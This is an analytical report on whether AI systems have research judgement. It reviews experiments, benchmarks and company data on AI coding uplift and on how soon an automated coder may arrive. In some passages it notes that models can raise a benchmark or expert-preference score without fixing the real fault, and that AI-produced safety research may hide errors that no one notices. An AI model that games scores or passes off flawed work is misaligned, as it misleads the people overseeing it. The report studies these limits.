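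The disagreement matters less than the percentiles suggest. Given the spread in the December 2025 model, a researcher at the 25th percentile gets about three-quarters of the median researcher's value from each experiment, while the top researcher gets 3.7 times as much as the median. If the lower half is narrower than a lognormal distribution implies, the 25th percentile is even closer to the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder with research judgement at the 25th percentile, working without human guidance, would probably be worth more than a median researcher because its engineering would make up for its weaker choices of experiment. They still expected it to be worth less than a researcher at the 90th percentile.

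Kokotajlo later checked what his own settings for the AI Futures Model implied about judgement, in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. With those settings, AI systems reach the point in May 2030 where they speed up coding as much as if every coder worked ten times as fast. By then they have the judgement of the median researcher at an AI company, which he thought sounded about right. The same settings put the automated coder in about 2029, so it would probably arrive with somewhat less than median judgement. The check shows that Kokotajlo's settings agree with his intuition, but it can't confirm either, because he chose the settings himself.

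### Judgement as experience

These percentiles represent judgement as a level that an AI system reaches and then keeps. A commenter on the AI Futures Model has instead proposed treating judgement as a stock that researchers build up by running experiments and lose as their field moves on.

On this view, research is exploration, and judgement consists of rules of thumb for planning it. People learn these rules from their own experiments and from those they read or hear about. Each discovery takes the field into less familiar territory, where the old rules work less well. A researcher who spent years learning which changes to a text-predicting model still help at a larger scale may have poor instincts about training agents to use a computer. How fast judgement goes out of date depends on how well its rules carry over to new problems, and nobody has measured this.

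If the commenter is right, reading everything that researchers have written would give an AI system one large boost in judgement, which would fade as the field moved on. Thinking harder about each experiment would help for a while, but probably less and less until new results came in. To keep up, the AI would have to learn from a steady supply of new experiments, and the number it needed would depend on how much it learned from each.

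This makes judgement more distinct from coding in one way, because it ties judgement to experience with expensive experiments at the edge of the field. But it also connects the two skills, because when AI writes the code, researchers with enough chips can run more experiments, and their judgement should improve faster. AI systems might gain even more, because a company can train one model on what thousands of its copies have learned, while a human researcher has one career to learn from. Kokotajlo suggests that this pooled learning could make up for how little today's systems learn from each example.

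The AI Futures Model includes none of this. In the model, AI judgement depends on effective compute and never goes out of date. If judgement does decay, the model may underestimate how long the best human researchers, who have the freshest experience, will remain useful.

### Perfect coding and no judgement

Given an exact description of the optimiser experiment, an AI system with perfect coding and no judgement would write faultless code, run both versions and report two losses. If someone told it to, it could calculate how likely a difference of that size was to arise by chance. But it could not judge whether the result justified a larger test, and if the researchers asked it to pick the next experiment, it would choose at random.

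An AI with no research judgement would do worse than random choice from a list like the one in Lifland's draft model. A team with *T* = 1 in that model draws from 10,000 experiments that somebody has already thought worth listing. The AI would have to choose from every possible change to the training program, and nearly all of those would do nothing or break the program.

Such a system would probably fail the tests for an automated coder. It couldn't fill the gaps in a researcher's vague instructions. Copies working in parallel could make up for bad guesses in a debugging problem with five possible causes, but not in one with five million, where the 5% compute limit rules out trying them all.

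The automated coder is a limiting case that lets forecasters hold the quality of experiments fixed and estimate the effect of faster coding alone. A more likely system would find the fault in a crashed training run faster than any engineer, but choose next year's research direction about as well as a middling researcher, or somewhat worse.

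## How well AI systems choose experiments so far

Since late 2025, researchers have tested AI systems' research judgement in several ways, with mixed results. Claude beat experienced researchers at finding ways to fix known faults in small models. But when asked which of two research proposals an expert preferred, most leading AI systems did no better than chance. Whether the AI can try out its ideas and see a score explains much of the difference.

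### Projects with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap.

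Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of agent time, which is about ten times what two people work in a week. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, so the project tested how well they select experiments and learn from the results. It didn't test whether they could set a direction, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Guessing which small gains will survive at scale is a large part of a researcher's judgement, but the scoring didn't reward the agents for it.

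A later study has more human researchers to compare with. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models, one at a time. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on several benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

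For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison is lopsided as a test of judgement because the researchers submitted about four ideas per fault and never saw a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and saw a score after each one. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The improvement is more than luck, since the top method for every fault also beat the untrained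 model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, but that check doesn't show how good the human ideas were.

The agents could try so many methods because each test took little compute. Training for 150 half-hour runs takes 75 GPU-hours, while Hugging Face used over 160,000 GPU-hours on experiments and debugging for SmolLM3. When tests are this small, agents can try every plausible method instead of choosing well among them. Chen and colleagues expect the search to slow for harder faults, which may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

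Two of their findings are more relevant to judgement. Later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, which suggests that the agents were learning from the results and not just guessing. Thirty new runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need research guidance from experienced humans.

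That conclusion holds only in a narrow sense. The agents needed no further guidance, but people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and all the agents had read the same survey of human research and mostly followed it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. In a single run without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 29.4% when they had it.

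The method also works on larger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet could only create training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic's own training had many other aims, so the comparison covers only these ten faults.

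The AI Futures Project's forecasters have cited another result on checkable tasks. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research judgement in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. This evaluation led Lifland to raise his settings for judgement. The project's August update doesn't describe the tasks or give the scores or the number of experts, so it isn't clear whether Opus 5 matched the experts when each had one try, which would be impressive, or after many more tries than they had.

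### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic has also tested single decisions. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a point where the researcher went in a direction that didn't help before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

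Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at moments it had picked because the researchers had chosen badly. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was beating it 64% of the time. Because the human choices were poor ones, these results don't show that Claude drew level with the researchers in general and then overtook them.

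Suppose two equally good researchers each choose well 70% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and a judge splits ties evenly. The second researcher wins 85% of the comparisons where the first chose badly, but only 35% of those where the first chose well. Someone who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge the second researcher.

Anthropic reports in a footnote that, on a separate set of 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran this test to check the judge for bias, and the result shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude suggests. It also gives a rough idea of how Claude compares overall. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, and every moment is like one set or the other, Mythos Preview would win half of all comparisons only if about two-thirds of the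 moments were detours, which would be a remarkably high error rate for Anthropic's researchers.

The rise from 51% to 64% between models is better evidence than the scores themselves, because all the models faced the same 129 moments. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The comparison is still weakened by the fact that the judge knew the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's step, which might have led to a worse one.

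The test measures tactical taste, the choice of how to approach a problem. In every session, a researcher had already decided that the problem was worth investigating.

### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026 by a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme and two Anthropic researchers, comes closer to measuring strategic taste. An AI system reads two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred, and it can't try either one first.

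Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the benchmark. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time.

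The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and all of their scores were within the range that chance could produce. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models, and even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance.

The human figure applies only to clear cases. The 83% agreement that Anthropic reports for pairs scored by the same two people comes from 50 pairs that had passed all the filters. Before the discussions, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which of two was better 53% of the time. After the discussions, they agreed 49% of the time, or 68% for judgements they held with strong confidence. For a typical pair of these proposals, two experts agreed about as often as chance would predict, so there was mostly no shared expert judgement to compare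 AI systems with.

In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed because they had different expectations about the science, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, perhaps because they were rushed. The researchers had two and a half hours for each group of 15 proposals, or six minutes alone and four minutes of discussion per proposal. The AI systems wrote a few thousand tokens at most. A reader of the benchmark objected that neither side had enough time or information for a considered opinion, since the AI systems couldn't search the web either.

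Another reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements with a colleague, while the models had worked alone. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a model that reasons before answering should be able to make better use of the time than it would in a staged discussion. Fable 5's results give this some support, since its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. No other model tested this way improved consistently with more reasoning.

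Part of the gap may come from the models misunderstanding the task. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, and the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. The models focused on this anyway, which hurt them most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions but only 60% overall, so it must have done much worse than chance on the 18 with the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

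*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure strategic taste, used citations instead of expert opinion. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 about training language models by trial and error, kept the 38 that proposed improvements to the training method, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations. It then gave AI systems short summaries of two papers at a time and asked which had gained citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, and longer summaries hardly helped.

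The result is weak evidence about judgement. A paper can collect citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous, and a summary may leave out the technical details that made the method work. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. They also had no human scores to compare with, so they can't rule out that human researchers would have done just as badly. They conclude only that these models didn't have superhuman research taste.

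### A whole project without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested all the parts of judgement together, except choosing the question. They took the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and a separate budget for chips to write a paper on each question. An author of each original paper then graded the result as if it were a conference submission.

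The two graders rejected the AI's papers, scoring the persona paper 2 and the paper on tables 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented chips and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

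The agents' first ideas were good too. Both graders thought them reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them too soon and settled for something less ambitious. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its grader called "a huge leap".

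A lack of feedback doesn't fully explain this, because the agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats, narrowing their claims and rerunning individual experiments. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although both had spent less than half of their $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

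Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards reporting negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

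Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. It used a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones, but most of the other problems came back. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. This makes it less likely that the failure was peculiar to one model or one piece of software. The researchers couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

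### Why the results disagree

The tests differ in what the AI has to choose, how its choices are judged, and whether it learns the result in time to try again.

| Test | What the AI chooses | What decides whether it chose well | Feedback along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's supervision project | Methods and experiments for a given problem | Share of a performance gap closed | A score |
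| Chen and colleagues | Training methods for a given fault | Benchmarks | A score after every run |
| Anthropic's next-step test | One step in an investigation | A Claude model that knows how the session ended | None |
| *TASTE* | One of two research proposals | An experienced researcher's preference | None |
| *TastyBench* | One of two published papers | Later citations | None |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Approach, experiments and conclusions for a given question | An author of the original paper | Reviews by AI |

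AI systems did best where they got a score. Anthropic describes its supervision project as open-ended research, while Kirgis and colleagues class it among tasks that a computer can check. Both descriptions fit, because the agents could choose any method but had a specific score to improve. A bad training method in Chen and colleagues' study got a low score, but without a score, bad work can pass for good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes important tasks whose results are hard to check, so AI systems doing it could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice.

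How well AI systems choose also depends on the size of the decision. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, most of the agents' steps were sensible when taken individually. Adding a robustness check is reasonable after one critical review but probably not after the tenth, and only someone looking at the project as a whole would notice the problem. An AI system could therefore do well on Anthropic's next-step test and still waste six days.

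An AI system can also agree with experts without being right. Suppose the experts in *TASTE* preferred the proposal that would have turned out better in 70% of the pairs. An AI system that always picked the better proposal would then score 70%, below the 77% for humans, who can share the experts' mistakes. No score on this benchmark could therefore show that an AI has better judgement than the experts. Some models that saw examples of the researchers' preferences looked for techniques that particular researchers liked, which can raise a model's score without teaching it anything about research. Testing methods on a benchmark avoids relying on experts' preferences, but a method can raise the benchmark score without fixing the fault that people care about.

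How much this matters for an AI company depends on how much of its research can be scored. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from a single brilliant idea. Much of that work can be scored, for example by the loss. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

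An experiment with a perfect score can still be too expensive to run 150 times. A company short of chips has to choose which experiments to run before it sees any scores. The studies with scores let the AI try repeatedly, while *TASTE* and *TastyBench* test choices made in advance but don't measure how the research would have gone. A better test for this purpose would give AI systems and researchers the same list of expensive experiments with known but unpublished results, and let each side pick a few.

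### Learning from past decisions

AI systems might score low on choices that can't be checked because they haven't had suitable training. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, using decisions by academic journals. They reduced published papers to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it. An AI system then had to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each paper, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

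In management research, eleven leading AI systems without special training were right 31.1% of the time on average. Excluding ties, the majority vote of experts from a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time. A small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,479 other pitches and their tiers, was right 59.2% of the time. In eight social sciences, the best trained model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology.

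The comparison gave the trained model an advantage, because it had seen thousands of examples of this exact task. Each expert rated eight pitches, and each pitch got only about three ratings, so the experts' majority vote was noisy. A journal's tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. Top journals favour certain topics, and a model that had learned to recognise those topics would score well. Gong and colleagues therefore treat the tier as a stand-in for a field's judgement rather than as a true measure of quality.

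Still, the study shows that a record of past choices can teach an AI system something that experts find hard to put into words and that leading models don't pick up from general training. Longer reasoning didn't make up for this in GPT-5.5, which did no better across the eight fields than when it answered directly.

An AI company has the results of its own past experiments, which suit its purposes better than journal tiers do. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether a change will work before anyone runs it, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. Such a model would learn mostly from experiments that somebody had already thought worth running, with little data on the ones the company had turned down. It might also go out of date. Gong and colleagues found that what their models had learned in management held up over time, but the tastes of management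 journals probably change more slowly than the problems at the frontier of AI research.

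## Why coding is expected to be automated first

AI systems choose experiments well when they get a score and unreliably when they don't. Code usually comes with something like a score, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. This is the main reason for expecting AI to take over coding before research judgement. The full argument has four premises:

1. A computer can check code quickly and cheaply, so companies can train models on it by trial and reward, while a research direction may take months to prove right.
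2. AI systems' measured coding ability has risen fast.
3. These gains carry over to real work at AI companies.
4. Once they have, people are left with judgement and not with some other part of engineering.

The third premise is the most disputed.

### Quick feedback

Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on checkable tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. The task might be to add the new optimiser to the training program, and the score might depend on whether the program still runs and passes its tests. If the check takes five minutes, one machine can score about 100,000 attempts a year. A team that needs three months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile gets four results a year.

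*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. It says the method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction.

Sceptics accept this premise too, but draw a different conclusion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, grants that Claude Mythos Preview is far better at coding than earlier models. But he thinks its techniques probably work best in fields like coding and mathematics, where a computer can formally verify an answer, so he doubts it is an important step towards broad superintelligence.

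Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* quotes an older prediction that computers would do best at problems with measurable criteria for success, because a programmer had to write rules for every contingency. The prediction proved wrong when deep learning produced models that do many tasks nobody wrote rules for. Measurable criteria still help, but now because they make reinforcement learning easier. The premise that checkable tasks will be automated first is therefore about which skills are easiest to train directly, and a model may learn others in the process.

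AI does seem to have gained some skills that automatic tests don't measure directly. A program can pass its tests and still be hard for a colleague to understand and extend, yet Anthropic reports that Claude has also improved at writing code that is easy to work with. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not all of them agree. Anthropic also notes that AI systems were once bad at explaining why a joke is funny and later became good at it, and suggests that research judgement may follow the same pattern. If so, slow feedback would delay AI research judgement without preventing it, and a delay is enough to support the argument that coding will be automated first.

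### Rising test scores

Anthropic's test of speeding up a small training program shows the rise in AI coding ability most plainly, because the task stays the same from model to model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast, but this doesn't show how far a person could get in a month. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so the result is no reason to expect that a real model could be trained 52 times as fast. Comparing the models with each other is more informative.

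Scores have also risen on CORE-Bench, a test closer to research in which an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the scale.

Time horizons cover a wider range of tasks. Anthropic puts their recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

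That is about where the old trend pointed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and doubling every four months would bring that to 40 hours after seven months. But the tasks have changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the earlier one was very uncertain. The journalist Timothy Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks, which left METR with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

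The tasks also differ from real work in ways that METR itself acknowledges. According to METR's list for the original set of tasks, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a mistake. In real work, an engineer who carelessly restarts a training run can waste a week on thousands of chips. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. That may be too strong, since models that do ever longer tasks of one kind are improving at something, but he is right that a model that can do METR's 12-hour tasks may not be able to do 12-hour tasks at OpenAI.

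Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there is no data at 95% or 99%. The difference between 50% and 95% matters most when nobody checks the work along the way. If a project needs ten tasks in a row to go right, a system that succeeds at each task half the time will finish about one project in a thousand, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish about six in ten.

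### Trials with open-source developers

At first, AI wrote a lot of code but saved little time. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* reports that AI helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024, and estimates that AI raised programmers' productivity by 3.6%. Experienced developers got nearly all of the gain, although less experienced ones used AI more.

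METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result describes tools from early 2025, though sceptics still cite it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first one, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that this time AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It cut the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. At face value, the returning developers' result is a coding uplift of about 1.2x, but both groups' intervals include no effect.

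METR considers the data unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, since they would have had to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

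Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each, saving 36 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no effect.

METR also paid $50 an hour in the second trial, down from $150 in the first, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate. It also thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data is only very weak evidence of how much more.

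These problems will get worse as AI improves, because fewer developers will agree to work without it. The best method for measuring uplift has become hard to use just as measuring it has become important. Most of the later evidence comes from the companies' own records and surveys.

### What the AI companies report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Its share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the rest includes code that other programs generated automatically.

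Claude's 80% share of the lines would mean a 5x coding uplift if those lines had taken 80% of the hours and now took none, but lines of code don't measure hours. Claude may write the long, routine parts of a program while an engineer spends the afternoon on twenty difficult lines, and engineers also have to direct Claude and review its work. The eightfold rise in code per engineer has a similar weakness as a measure of uplift.

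In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4x. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, and including others could have greatly exaggerated the gain. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so it would be wrong to count all four years as time saved.

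Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4x, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question. Developers have misjudged their own speed before, as METR's research has shown. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that by October, employees were giving estimates of up to 12x in informal Slack polls. METR, which examined the polls for its November report on Anthropic's overall pace, called them very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

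In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Because the index covers more than code, it is more direct evidence about the third premise than a count of lines of code. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

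In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement uses a similar comparison. The poll was small, and although it shows that researchers find an AI assistant more useful than a human one, it doesn't show that the company could do without its engineers.

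In an outside study, Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each accepted change, and Epoch AI added up each contributor's hours for each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, more than anyone could have done by hand, up from 2% a year earlier.

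The 2% is about two days out of only 101. The next two quarters included many more days and had around 1%, which makes the rise in 2026 clearer. Even then, the accepted work on three days out of four would have taken an unaided engineer less than 12 hours.

Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was typically 2.5 times the lowest. And Codex, a tool for programmers, may be easier for AI to work on than the software that trains a frontier model.

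### From written code to released software

Economists have also tracked code from writing to published product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The matched developers had been equally active beforehand, a precaution because people often try a new tool when they start a busy project.

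They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. Developers who had adopted all three increased their activity by the following factors:

| Measure of activity | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5x |
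| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work needed at each later stage, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code arriving at a stage and the human effort there. An elasticity of zero would mean extra code can't make up for missing effort at all, so 0.25 means it can do so only a little.

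Suppose code and effort count equally at one stage. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output is (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by about 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, unless people put in more effort or AI also takes over their part.

In four large app stores, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't separate these explanations.

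An AI company's training software doesn't have to win customers, so the app-store result is little evidence about it. Demirer and colleagues also had no data on software that companies use only internally, which includes most of what an automated coder would write. Counting releases may also understate the gain if each release now contains more. But at an AI company too, human work slows down everything that AI speeds up. The 17-fold increase in lines of code is a very poor measure of uplift, and Anthropic's eightfold increase is the same kind of measure.

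### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can do at an AI company. From data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' agents, he calculated that the agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

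For comparison, he estimated time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with every five additional points on the index. His estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its real horizon, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its real horizon.

OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. Its agents' success rates on research tasks, without human help, were 23% in March and 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and 13% and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. METR finds a time horizon by fitting a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer. Fitting such a curve to OpenAI's two rates for each month, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives these horizons:

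| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's partly by luck, because Naam raised his number to allow for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, while the table's figures include no such correction. The 80% horizons are also far below two hours, where OpenAI's published ranges begin, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The 50% horizon for October is more reliable because it falls inside the range, and it also supports Naam. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, was more than five times as long.

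Part of the gap arises because METR measures its tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth as long. Naam mentions this and replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. But if this difference in speed accounted for a full factor of ten, the remaining gaps would be only about threefold and fourfold. OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded.

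Anthropic has published a much higher success rate. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. One of these problems was the crash in tens of thousands of training jobs, which would have taken a person days of work. Naam leaves Anthropic out because it hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and uses a Claude model to judge success, while OpenAI sorts tasks by length. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the measurement.

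Naam's second claim is that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, but whether it is depends on the success rate chosen. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The rough fit also shows slow growth in the 80% horizon, only about a quarter in seven months. But the 50% horizon grows to more than two and a half times its length in that time, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend.

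The two horizons can move so differently because task length now matters less to whether an agent succeeds. Doubling a task's length cut the success rate almost by half in March, but by only about a quarter in October. Many of the remaining failures must have other causes, such as the kind of task. If agents failed a quarter of all tasks for reasons unrelated to length, they couldn't reach 80% even on one-minute tasks.

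Researchers also change which tasks they give their agents, and OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that this may explain some of the improvement. The change could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder three-hour tasks. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania cites one of Naam's charts as a sign that graphs of exponential progress can mislead. Naam concedes that exponential growth, if it continued, would soon close even a large gap. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Such a gap would delay the automated coder without casting doubt on whether it will arrive.

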